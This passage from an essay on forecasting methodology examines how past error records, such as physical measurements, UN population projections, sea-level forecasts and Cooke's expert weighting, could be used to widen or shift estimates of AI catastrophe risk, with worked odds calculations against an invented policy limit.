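A reader raised the same objection with Narayanan and Kapoor, asking whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high. Their essay lists several reasons forecasters might exaggerate the danger. For example, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they call the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and leave them out, on the grounds that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This may be a fair rule for a political argument, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, so an analyst can't use it to decide which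 way to move an estimate.

Forecasters could also try to build a record from events more like the one they are forecasting. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard on which several AI models continually estimate the chances of catastrophe. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, the questions range from AI causing the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger ones from them. Scientists extrapolate from small asteroids to big ones in a similar way, but they have a physical law that connects the sizes, and forecasters of AI losses do not. A fraud that costs a billion pounds may have little in common with a loss of control that kills 800 million people.

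### What the sceptics would do instead

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* more specifically recommends funding research on neglected questions, such as how criminals actually use AI, and collecting better information on failures. It also recommends that governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of AI accidents would be useful however dangerous AI turns out to be.

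Their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this to particular threats. For cyberattacks, they propose helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and repair weaknesses. For biological weapons, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which works whether or not the attacker used AI. They don't rule out precautionary limits on AI companies but want a stronger justification for these than for other measures. They acknowledge that governments have so far done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, new funding and cooperation among many agencies.

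Other critics of probability estimates would study how a disaster could happen. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining each pathway to catastrophe and the assumptions behind it. It criticises a RAND study for assessing only whether AI could cause extinction. The study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Harford recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still left the company unprepared for laptops.

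People who do without a numerical risk estimate don't all favor the same policy. *Radical Optionality* also starts from deep uncertainty about advanced AI, but it concludes that governments should act now to build the capacity to oversee it. Its argument still relies on a rough probability, because it assumes a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid such judgements either. Most of their resilience measures would help whatever happens, but they also favour making powerful AI widely available, including through models that anyone can download. They admit in *AI as Normal Technology* that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That makes sense if the danger is unlikely or would develop slowly enough for governments to react, but both are forecasts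 about AI risk.

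## What makes one record a better guide than another

An analyst who borrows a record despite these objections needs a reason to choose it over the others. Shlyakhter advised choosing the most similar record, but a record can resemble an AI risk estimate in some ways and not in others. Six features seem worth comparing: who made the estimates, what method they used, what kind of quantity they estimated, how far ahead they looked, how soon they learned the outcome, and how cases entered the record. The last is more about whether the record is representative than whether it is similar, since a record on exactly the right subject will still mislead if it contains only famous mistakes.

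| Record | Estimator | Method | Quantity | Time horizon | Feedback | How cases entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI catastrophe estimates, for comparison* | AI experts and superforecasters | Mostly informal judgement | One-off event | Up to about 80 years | None | Not applicable |
| Physical measurements | Scientists | Instruments, plus a judged allowance for hidden errors | Fixed value | None | Repeat measurements | Nearly all published results in a field |
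| Technology, energy and population | Official bodies, experts, futurists | Models, scenarios, informal judgement | Trends, costs, inventions | Mostly 3 to 30 years | Slow, and often ignored | Full sets for official projections, hand-picked for inventions |
| AI progress | Many of the same people | Mostly informal judgement | Test scores, revenue | Mostly 1 to 3 years | Within months | Questions set in advance, but few and related |
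| Geopolitics | Experts, analysts, superforecasters | Mostly informal judgement | One-off events | Mostly under 2 years, a few 25 | Quick in tournaments | Questions set in advance, with very rare events mostly left out |
| Rare disasters | Engineers and managers | Adding up listed causes | Accidents in known machines | Years of operation | Almost none before an accident | Mostly estimates that an accident made famous |

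Some of these entries are open to dispute. The method in physics could count as quite unlike AI forecasting, but the part that goes wrong is usually the allowance for hidden errors, which physicists set by judgement. The record of official energy projections is complete, but their ranges came without probabilities, which may exaggerate the measured overconfidence. People who forecast AI progress get quick feedback on test scores but none on harm, so the entry "within months" overstates how good their feedback is. Geopolitical events resemble a catastrophe because they depend on human decisions, though a failed negotiation is far more ordinary than extinction. Engineers' methods are close to those of a forecaster who adds up the risks from separate AI scenarios, but much less close to those of someone who judges the total directly.

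### Which similarities matter

Comparisons in which one feature changes and the rest stay roughly the same are a better guide than counting matches in the table, which would treat all six features as equally important. The records contain several such comparisons.

The time horizon seems to matter less than one would expect, at least over short spans. The US energy office misjudged its uncertainty by about the same factor in forecasts three and seven years ahead. Data quality also made little difference in the UN's population projections. Shlyakhter and Kammen's *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events* separately examines 37 industrialised countries, where censuses are generally more reliable. Surprises were slightly less common there, but a u of about 3 still fitted. France's 1985 population differed from the projection by 5.3 times the claimed standard deviation.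 The forecasters apparently narrowed their range for France because they knew the data were good, so they were still overconfident.

Feedback and familiarity seem to matter more. An hour of training halved overconfidence in the Good Judgment Project. The leading national laboratories judged their errors much better on the physical standards they regularly compared than on chemical samples.

It also matters whether an estimate comes from one person or a group. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants' median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The 3% and 0.38% estimates for extinction are also group medians, so an analyst who corrects them with a record of individuals' errors may overcorrect, unless the group shares a mistake that the median doesn't remove.

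A record must resemble the new estimate more closely to justify shifting a range than to justify widening it. In nearly every subject researchers have examined, large errors are more common than a normal curve implies, so even a loosely related record is some reason to widen. The direction of error is much less consistent. In the same tournament, the XPT's participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology, and the energy office's errors in forecasting coal prices changed direction over time. A record used to shift a range should therefore concern nearly the same quantity, the same kind of forecaster and a recent period.

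### Does calibration carry over?

The main evidence that a record from one subject can help correct estimates in another is that errors in unrelated subjects follow a similar pattern. In all of Shlyakhter's data, which covered particles, uranium in soil, national populations and energy use, errors became rarer roughly exponentially as they got larger, with values of u between about 1 and 3. He thought it might be possible to sort scientific models into a few groups by reliability and give each group a default correction for use where no record exists.

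Part of the similarity comes from Shlyakhter's method. He dropped the most extreme errors from the physics, population and energy data, which removed many of the cases where the subjects differed most, and then summarized the rest of each set with a single number. He reports that a colleague fitted the physics data well with two other formulas, one of which treated overestimates and underestimates separately. Shlyakhter preferred the simpler formula because it made data sets easier to compare. That is a reasonable choice, but a formula chosen for this purpose will tend to make different records look alike.

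The common shape is a good reason to expect heavy tails in AI risk estimates, but even if the similarity is real, the analyst still has to choose how much to widen the range. A u of 1 makes a 95% range 1.9 times as wide, and a u of 3 makes it 4.1 times as wide.

The XPT provides a more direct test, because the same people made short-run and long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations, none statistically significant, between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of risk by 2100.

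This result is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. If the calculation included all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be significant. But a score on 38 questions depends partly on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If luck accounts for 70% of the differences in scores, a true correlation of 0.27 between skill and belief would show up as only about 0.15, while a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.33, well above the threshold. So the most skilled participants probably don't cluster strongly at either end of the risk debate, but they could lean toward one.

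The participants were also too similar in skill for a sensitive test. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions could detect large differences in skill, but the most and least accurate groups within the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. If everyone in a study is about equally skilled, skill will hardly correlate with anything, even if it matters a lot in the wider population.

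A larger correlation between accuracy and belief would have shown only that accurate forecasters think the risk is higher, or lower, than others do. It would not have tested the assumption behind borrowing an error record, which is that people who state overly narrow ranges on one subject also do so on another. The correlation would still be zero if every participant were equally overconfident about both 2025 and 2100, so the null result is no evidence against widening everyone's ranges.

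### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to make the record more similar to the target. In his method, often called the classical model and described in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, experts answer test questions from their own field before they estimate the unknown quantity. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts do not. There are usually about ten questions, which in a study of volcanic hazards might cover past eruptions.

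For each one, an expert gives three values: a low one with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. This creates four intervals, and for a well-calibrated expert the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke's calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one did. To calculate it, the analyst first measures how far the observed shares *s* are from the expected shares *p* over *N* questions:

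D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

The score is approximately the chance that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D.

For example, two experts, Anna and Ben, might each answer ten questions. Anna's ranges miss one true value, which is above her high figure. Of the other nine, five fall below her middle value and four above it, which gives her a calibration score of 0.68. Ben's ranges miss five true values, two below and three above. Of the other five, three fall below his middle value and two above it, and his score is 0.014. The analyst weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can do well by giving uselessly wide ones. If their ranges were equally narrow, Anna would count about 49 times as much as Ben, but an expert whose calibration score is below a chosen threshold gets no weight.

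Critics have disputed whether the weights improve estimates beyond the test questions. Early evaluations scored the weighted combination on the same questions that had determined the weights, which favours the combination. In a 2008 comment on the method, the decision analyst Robert Clemen scored it on questions he had held back and found no clear advantage over giving every expert equal weight. Cooke objected to holding back one question at a time. If Ben was badly wrong about a question, removing it raises his weight, and the analyst then tests the combination on that question.

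In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them on the questions used to set the weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about once in a thousand times. This is fairly good evidence that calibration carries over between questions in one field, although it comes partly from the method's inventor. However, the held-back questions were also test questions, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts can rarely check the method on the quantities they wanted to know.

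Applying the method to AI catastrophe would require test questions that resemble it. Questions about accidents, misuse and government responses are closer to catastrophe than questions about next year's test scores, which are easy to write but concern AI systems' abilities. An analyst could include both kinds to see whether experts' calibration differs between them.

### A borrowed correction after three decades

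Enough time has passed to partly check Shlyakhter and Kammen's correction to sea-level projections. Oerlemans's *A projection of future sea level* (1989) gave a most likely rise of 33 centimetres by 2050, with a standard deviation of 32 centimetres. Shlyakhter and Kammen's letter *Sea-level rise or fall?* (1992) used the borrowed u = 1 and raised the estimated chance of a rise above one metre by 2050 from 0.5% to 5%.

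The increase depended partly on the standard deviation of the original estimate. Shlyakhter and Kammen fitted their own curve to Oerlemans's calculation and got 26 centimetres, while Oerlemans's own figure was 32. With 32, the normal curve gives a 1.8% chance of a rise of more than a metre even before the correction. The correction had multiplied the chance of a rise above 150 centimetres by about 3,400, but using Oerlemans's figure reduces that multiplier to roughly 230. An error in copying or refitting the original range can therefore matter as much as the choice of record.

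The outcome for 2050 is still unknown, but a table in the IPCC's *Sea Level Rise*, a chapter of the UN climate panel's 1990 report, lists Oerlemans's estimate for 2025 as 20 centimetres above the level of the 1980s, with a range of 0 to 40. That range is probably one standard deviation either side, since his standard deviation for 2050 is also about as large as the estimate. The corrected ranges below use Shlyakhter and Kammen's widening factors:

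| 95% range | Rise by 2025 (cm) | Rise by 2050 (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −19 to 59 | −30 to 96 |
| Widened with u = 1 (physical measurements) | −54 to 94 | −86 to 152 |
| Widened with u = 3 (population and energy) | −141 to 181 | −224 to 290 |
| Observed | about 12 | not yet known |

The observed figure is approximate. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* gives a rise of 9 centimetres over 30 years of satellite measurements, and the years before and after add about 3 centimetres.

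The outcome fell well inside the original range, about 0.4 claimed standard deviations from the estimate. It also fell inside the wider ranges, but almost any outcome would have. A result this close to the estimate is about one and a half times as likely under Oerlemans's stated uncertainty as under u = 1, which is very weak evidence against the correction. Oerlemans had already stated an uncertainty as large as the estimate itself, so there was less overconfidence to correct than in a typical physical measurement.

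Shlyakhter and Kammen were mainly concerned with extreme rises, which this comparison can't test. To reach one metre by 2050, the sea would now have to rise about ten times as fast as it did on average over the satellite period. That is very unlikely, but events with a 5% chance should fail to happen 19 times out of 20. The table also shows a problem with widening a range symmetrically. With u = 3, the range for 2050 includes a fall in sea level of more than two metres, which nobody thought possible. An analyst who takes a width from a past error record still has to apply what is known about the subject.

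The IPCC's early projections of sea-level rise were also fairly accurate overall. In 1990 its best estimate under business-as-usual emissions was a rise of 18 centimetres by 2030, with a range of 8 to 29. That best estimate is a little over 4 millimetres a year, compared with the 3.4 measured by satellite from 1992 to 2016, according to the European Geosciences Union (EGU) blog. The IPCC's 1996 report projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the following 30 years, and Tulane University reports that the actual rise was 9.

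The 1996 total was more accurate than its parts. The report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by at least 1 centimetre. In 1990 the IPCC had assumed that changes in the flow of the ice sheets were too slow to matter, and put Antarctica's contribution by 2030 between −0.8 centimetres and zero. Scientists then knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise the ice from below. An analyst who checked only the totals would conclude that the IPCC understood sea level very well, and would miss an error in the process most likely to cause an extreme rise.

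Shlyakhter had noticed the same danger in climate models. Two models predicted nearly the same warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 4.0 °C and 4.2 °C, but only because the differences in how they treated clouds and ice cancelled out.

This is a reason to match records to the parts of an estimate that has several. Shlyakhter and Kammen wrote sea-level rise as a product of five factors: population, energy use per person, carbon dioxide per unit of energy, warming per unit of carbon dioxide, and sea-level rise per degree of warming. They thought u = 1 suited the last two, which come from physical models, and their own results gave u = 3 for population and energy. Someone forecasting AI risk could similarly use errors in past AI progress forecasts to correct the estimated date of a dangerous ability, and errors in past geopolitical forecasts to correct the estimated chance that governments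 respond in time.

Shlyakhter and Kammen also corrected a UN population projection using the UN's own past errors on the same subject. The UN had projected that France would have 58.86 million people in 2005, with a range from just under 58 million to 59.65 million. The correction, with u = 3, widened the range to between 55.20 and 62.11 million. The actual population, not counting the overseas territories, was about 61 million, which was outside the UN's range but inside the corrected one. The UN's 1985 projection for France had been too high and its 2005 projection was too low, so lowering the 2005 projection to correct for the earlier error would have made it less accurate. This is only one country, but the result agrees with the larger test on energy forecasts, where a range built from an office's own errors did better than the office's scenarios.

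### Guarding against a convenient choice

When several records are defensible, an analyst can choose the one that gives a welcome answer, perhaps without noticing. The same can happen when the analyst chooses what probability to assign to a forecaster's range. For the UN's old population projections, Shlyakhter and Kammen first assumed 50% and later 68%, but for its new ones they assumed 95%, to allow for what they called the "(hopefully) improved reliability" of recent forecasts. Shlyakhter assumed 99% for a range of results from climate models.

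The assumptions are all defensible, but they affect the answer a lot. If Shlyakhter and Kammen had treated the UN's new range for France as a 68% range, like the old ones, the corrected range would have run from about 51.6 to 65.3 million, twice as wide. There is no sign that they chose the assumptions to get a particular result, but a less careful analyst easily could.

One safeguard is to write down the criteria for choosing a record before calculating anything. They would cover which features count as similar, how much each matters, which errors to exclude, and what probability to assign to ranges that had no stated probability. Someone who doesn't know the estimate could then choose the record. This stops the analyst from changing the criteria after seeing the answer, and lets critics debate them separately from the result. It doesn't make the criteria correct, and the choice is never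 completely blind, since anyone who knows the subject knows that errors in population forecasts widen a range more than errors in particle mass measurements do.

Shlyakhter also recommended that analysts first work out the uncertainty by the usual method and then apply a clearly stated correction factor. He was responding to the complaint that a default factor ignores the quality of the particular study. Some studies are much better than the average one in the record, and a reader who knows that a study is one of them can remove the factor or use a smaller one.

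Reporting results from several records shows how much the corrected estimate depends on the choice of record, but only if the list is fair. Someone who wants a high estimate could list four records that raise it and one that lowers it, and the average would look impartial. Settling the list beforehand also helps here, as does giving each result separately instead of averaging them.

A third option is to create a better record. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking forecasters about nearer events that might be early warnings of a catastrophe. A good set of such events would correlate strongly with the catastrophe and weakly with one another, so that each provides separate information. They also suggest a score for how informative forecasters expect an event to be. If A is the nearer event and X the distant one, then

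evidence ratio = |average forecast of X if A happens − average forecast of X if it doesn't| / average spread of the forecasts in the two cases

The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In one illustration, forecasters give a 45% chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. If the standard deviations were 20 and 10 percentage points, the ratio would be the 35-point gap divided by the average spread of 15, or about 2.3. For a question on whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, the ratio would be about zero.

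A high ratio shows only that forecasters agree about what an event would mean, and they could all be wrong. Biosecurity experts had said that the risk of an epidemic would rise fivefold if AI matched virologists on a test, but after AI did so, a later group estimated about the same risk as before. A useful event also has to be reasonably likely. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of human extinction, but is so unlikely that people would almost certainly learn nothing from a question about it. A deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely change the long-run risk, so they look for events between these extremes.

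They also admit that nobody knows how fast the link between accuracy on near and distant forecasts weakens with time. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and should provide some evidence by showing whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought it unlikely.

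## How the choice of record changes a corrected estimate

Suppose an adviser estimates a 0.1% chance of some AI catastrophe over the next ten years, with a 95% range from 0.01% to 1%, and the government will tolerate a risk of up to 2%. These invented numbers let us apply each record to the same estimate and compare the results. Before any correction, the whole range is below the government's limit.

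The calculation works best in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 1% is 1 to 99. Odds multiplied by any number still convert to a probability below 100%. If the analyst instead multiplied probabilities, as in Shlyakhter's benzene example, one of the corrections below would put the upper end at more than 1,300%.

The adviser's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and the upper end of 1% is about ten times that. In a 95% range, the upper end is 1.96 claimed standard deviations from the middle, so each standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 3.25. If a record shows that a 95% range should reach *k* claimed standard deviations, then

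corrected upper odds = (1/999) × 3.25ᵏ

| Record | Correction | Middle estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical forecasts, if well calibrated | None (u = 0) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Physical measurements | Wider range (u = 1) | 0.1% | 8% |
| Population and energy forecasts | Wider range (u = 3) | 0.1% | 93% |
| AI progress forecasts | Risk multiplied by 2.5 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Reactor accidents | Risk multiplied by 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% |

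Only the first correction keeps the upper end below the government's limit.

### Corrections that widen the range

With u = 1, the range reaches 3.8 claimed standard deviations, which multiplies the odds by about 88 and puts the upper end at 8%. With u = 3, it reaches 8.1, which multiplies the odds by about 14,000. The range then runs from about 1 in 14 million to 93%, so the government learns almost nothing from it.

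If the limit is 2%, the choice between these two records makes no difference, because both put the upper end above the limit. A u of only about 0.35 would be enough to exceed it, so the verdict depends on whether the adviser is even slightly overconfident. If the limit were 10%, the choice would matter, because the estimate would pass with the physics correction but fail with the population correction.

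A borrowed record can change the conclusion of a real study in the same way. Shlyakhter examined studies of whether electromagnetic fields at work cause leukaemia. One study of electricians found three times the normal risk, with a 95% range of 1.3 to 7.0 times. The result counted as statistically significant because the range excluded 1, which would mean no effect. Widening the range with u = 1 gives about 0.6 to 15, which includes 1, so the result is no longer significant. Results from 31 such studies also had heavier tails than a normal curve, and u = 1 fitted them better.

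Shlyakhter still thought it premature to conclude that the fields were harmless. Epidemiologists could argue that most hidden errors in these studies, such as misjudging who had been exposed, make a real danger look smaller. If so, a correction that widens the range equally in both directions is wrong. He suggested checking the errors in studies of risks already known not to exist, which would be a closer match than errors in physics.

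An analyst who uses the geopolitical record to correct the adviser's range would leave it unchanged only if they used average calibration. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were overconfident by a few percentage points overall, but that their completely certain forecasts came true 84% of the time. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance is 99.9% sure that it won't happen. If the analyst treated that as certainty and applied the 84% figure, the estimated risk would rise to 16%.

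That would be a poor use of the record. The intelligence agency that ran the tournament avoided questions whose outcome it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because they were too easy. Forecasters who claimed certainty were therefore usually answering a hard question, and their claims of certainty did worst when made soon after a question opened. This selection also weakens the case for leaving the adviser's range unchanged, because the tournament barely tested probabilities as low as 0.1%.

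Corrections to single probabilities vary just as much. The formula that Mandel and Barnes used lowers an estimate of 0.1% to about 1 in 4 million with the setting that suited the Canadian intelligence analysts. It raises the same estimate to 6% with a setting that roughly fits the overconfident experts in Tetlock's early study.

The right correction can vary even within one tournament. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that in the Good Judgment Project, combined forecasts from many people working independently were most accurate after a strong push away from 50%. Forecasts from ordinary teams needed a weaker push, and those from superforecaster teams needed none, because the members had already shared what they knew. An analyst therefore needs to know both what the forecast is about and how the adviser reached 0.1%.

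### What the original range meant

So far the adviser has said that the range has a 95% chance of containing the true risk. Many reports give only a low and a high figure, and the analyst has to guess what chance the estimator had in mind. The guess changes the claimed standard deviation, and with it the corrected upper end:

| Assumed chance that 0.01% to 1% contains the truth | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 3 |
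|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 68% | 8.5% | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 95% | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 3% | 59% |

Treating the range as a 68% interval with no correction for overconfidence gives 8.5%, while treating it as a 95% interval and applying the physics record gives 8%. Compared with an uncorrected 95% interval, each makes the range a little under twice as wide on the odds scale, so misjudging the probability the range was meant to cover can change the result as much as choosing a different record.

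The same guess affects the record. The u of 3, which makes a 95% range about four times as wide, depends on Shlyakhter's assumption that the UN meant its population ranges as 68% ranges. If the UN meant them as 95% ranges, the factor for the same countries would be about eight, and the adviser's upper end would rise from 93% to more than 99.99%. An analyst can avoid both guesses for a new estimate by asking the adviser for a probability, but nobody can now ask the UN's 1973 forecasters what they meant by their ranges.

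The method also favours estimators who are more overconfident than the people in the record, because u multiplies whatever width they claim. Suppose a second adviser gives the same 0.1% but claims a 95% range of only 0.05% to 0.2%. With u = 3, the upper end is 1.7%, which passes the government's test. The first adviser, who gave a wider range and was more candid about the uncertainty, fails even with u = 1.

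Advisers may also narrow their ranges as they learn more, and the analyst has to decide whether the extra precision is justified. Shlyakhter found that successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives moved closer to the true value over the years, but their errors did not shrink relative to the claimed uncertainty. Many errors still exceeded two claimed standard deviations. This suggests that a narrower range based on better data still needs correcting by about the same factor.

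The analyst could partly remedy this by setting a minimum width for the range before applying u, perhaps based on how much independent experts disagree. The analyst would then have to explain the choice of minimum too, and that choice would affect the answer as directly as u does.

### Corrections that move the estimate

The record of AI progress forecasts is better suited to shifting an estimate than to widening its range, because the clearest errors were all in one direction. To apply this record, the analyst first splits the risk into two parts. Suppose the adviser thought there was a 10% chance that AI would gain some dangerous ability within ten years, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it did. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the original 0.1%.

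An analyst might think the adviser underestimates AI progress, as the superforecasters did in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, where they gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that later happened. Raising the 10% to 25%, close to the domain experts' average, makes the overall risk 0.25%, two and a half times the original. If the range keeps its width on the odds scale, its upper end rises to 2.5%, and the estimate fails the government's test even if the range isn't widened.

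The size of this shift is a judgement, because the probabilities forecasters gave to four past results don't determine the right probability for a new one. Even if the ability were certain to arrive, the risk could rise only tenfold, to 1%. The shift is smaller if a catastrophe could happen without the ability. If the chance of catastrophe without the ability were 0.05%, the adviser's 0.1% would imply a 0.55% chance with it. Raising the chance of the ability to 25% would then bring the total to only 0.175%.

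These corrections leave the 1% chance of harm unchanged, but that estimate may instead be too high, as were the forecasts of how much AI would help novices in a biology laboratory. If the adviser had overstated it by a factor of 2.5, the two errors would cancel and the original 0.1% would be right.

The two parts can also be hard to separate because many abilities come in degrees, unlike the all-or-nothing ability in the example and in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI matching expert virologists. The risk may not rise in proportion to the ability. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that 50% of novices with AI succeeded in a future trial instead of 5%, the median estimate of outbreak risk was only about four times as high.

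The record of rare disasters also changes the estimate. The reactor multiplier of four would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and its upper end to 3.9%. But that multiplier is based on three accidents, and the multipliers compatible with them would put the upper end between 0.8% and 11%. The multiplier of 1.5 for the Space Shuttle engineers, which is based on two accidents, would give an upper end of 1.5% and pass the test.

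An analyst might reasonably shift an estimate and also widen its range. Moving the estimate to 0.25% and then applying u = 1 gives an upper end of about 18%. But part of the overconfidence that u measures may come from the same mistake that the shift corrects. If forecasters missed several AI results because they all expected slow progress, shifting the centre of their forecasts already removes some of the large errors. Counting those errors again in u would make the range too wide.

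Shlyakhter's benzene calculation shows another way to allow for error twice. The cancer risk came to 8.8 in a billion when high-end values for soil contamination, soil swallowed and the chemical's strength were multiplied together and body weight was assumed to be low. That was close to the upper figure he got by applying u = 1 to the whole calculation. He called the match a coincidence and warned that in other cases the high-end method might not be cautious enough. Still, an adviser who has chosen pessimistic values for each part of an AI estimate has already made some allowance for error, and an analyst should remove that allowance before widening the range.

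### Mixing the records

An analyst who can't decide among u = 0, 1 and 3 can give each a one-third chance of being right and combine the three curves. Under the combined curve, it takes 5.3 claimed standard deviations to cover 95% of errors, which puts the upper end at about 35%. The combination is much less of a compromise than it looks, because the widest record supplies about nine tenths of the probability beyond that point.

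| Records in the mixture | Upper end |
|---|---|
| u = 0 and 1, equal weights | 3.7% |
| u = 0 and 1 at 45% each, u = 3 at 10% | about 7% |
| u = 0 at 25%, u = 1 at 50%, u = 3 at 25% | about 24% |
| u = 0, 1 and 3, equal weights | about 35% |
| u = 0, 1, 3 and 11, equal weights | over 99.9% |

This is arguably prudent because the analyst doesn't know which record applies. An analyst who sees a one in three chance that the adviser is as overconfident as the UN's forecasters should take seriously the high risks that would follow. Dropping the widest record because its result is inconvenient would repeat the mistake that makes forecasters' ranges too narrow.

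But equal weights often reflect how someone drew up the list. In the third row, the analyst has only counted particle physics and nuclear physics as separate records, both with u = 1, and this lowers the upper end from 35% to 24%. The last row adds the UN projections with no countries excluded, which need a u of about 11. Neither change adds information about AI or the adviser. The 35% is therefore prudent only if the analyst can defend the one-third weight on u = 3 on grounds other than the list, for example by showing that the adviser's method resembles the UN's.

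Treating every wider range as the safer choice also has a drawback. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises intelligence agencies for warning analysts about overconfidence without first checking whether they are overconfident or underconfident. It argues that such warnings mainly make analysts more hesitant about everything, which leaves decision-makers with less useful assessments. The same could happen with a default u. If every estimate of catastrophic risk had an upper end of 35%, a government could no longer use the upper ends to tell which dangers deserved attention first.

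The upper end stays above the invented 2% limit even without u = 3, so an analyst can report that the estimate fails under any mixture that gives substantial weight to the physics record. For a 10% limit, the result would depend on the weight given to u = 3, and the analyst should say so.

### The mean and the upper end

The government's limit is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the upper end of the estimate or its mean must stay below 2%. The upper end is a value that the risk probably won't exceed. The *mean* is the average of the values the risk might have, weighted by how likely each one is. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the mean is about 5%, which is also the overall chance of the catastrophe, given what the analyst knows.

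Wider ranges raise the mean even when the middle estimate stays at 0.1%, because the risk has much more room to be higher than 0.1% than lower. These are approximate figures for the original estimate:

| Record | Mean | Upper end | Chance that the risk exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| u = 1 | 1.1% | 8% | 8% |
| u = 3 | 6.6% | 93% | 19% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 2.7% | 35% | 9% |

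With the physics record, the estimate meets the limit if the limit applies to the mean, but not if it applies to the upper end. Even with u = 3, which puts the mean at more than three times the limit, there is an 81% chance that the risk is below 2%.

A government that wants to prevent as many deaths as possible with a fixed budget should compare mean risks, because expected deaths are the mean risk multiplied by the number of people who would die. If it compared the upper ends of the ranges, it would spend most on the dangers people understood least. The upper end is more useful when someone must show that an activity is safe before starting it, as a reactor's owner must. A wide range is then a reason to refuse permission or ask for more evidence, even if the mean is acceptable.

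The mean is still sensitive to the choice of record. It differs by a factor of about 33 between u = 0 and u = 3, compared with 93 for the upper end. In the equal mixture, more than four fifths of the mean comes from u = 3. With u = 3, about 70% of the mean comes from the roughly 6% chance that the catastrophe is more likely than not. The adviser, who put the risk at one in a thousand, would presumably consider that absurd.

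Shlyakhter recognised the problem and suggested using outside evidence to limit the tails. If the evidence sets a firm maximum, the analyst can cut the curve off there and rescale the rest. In the example with u = 3, ruling out any risk above 50% would lower the upper end from 93% to about 24%. Evidence about catastrophes is seldom so firm. Shlyakhter thought the uncertainty should also reflect vaguer limits, but he gave no method for this.

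One method is to weight each possible risk by how well it fits the past record. Suppose that equally dangerous systems had operated for ten years under the same conditions without a catastrophe. A 90% risk would have had only a 10% chance of producing that record, whereas a 0.1% risk would almost certainly have produced it. Reweighting the u = 3 curve cuts the mean from 6.6% to 2.2%, because it removes most of the weight on near-certain disasters. A new kind of AI has no such record, so the analyst has to justify any limit on the tail with an argument about how the catastrophe could happen.
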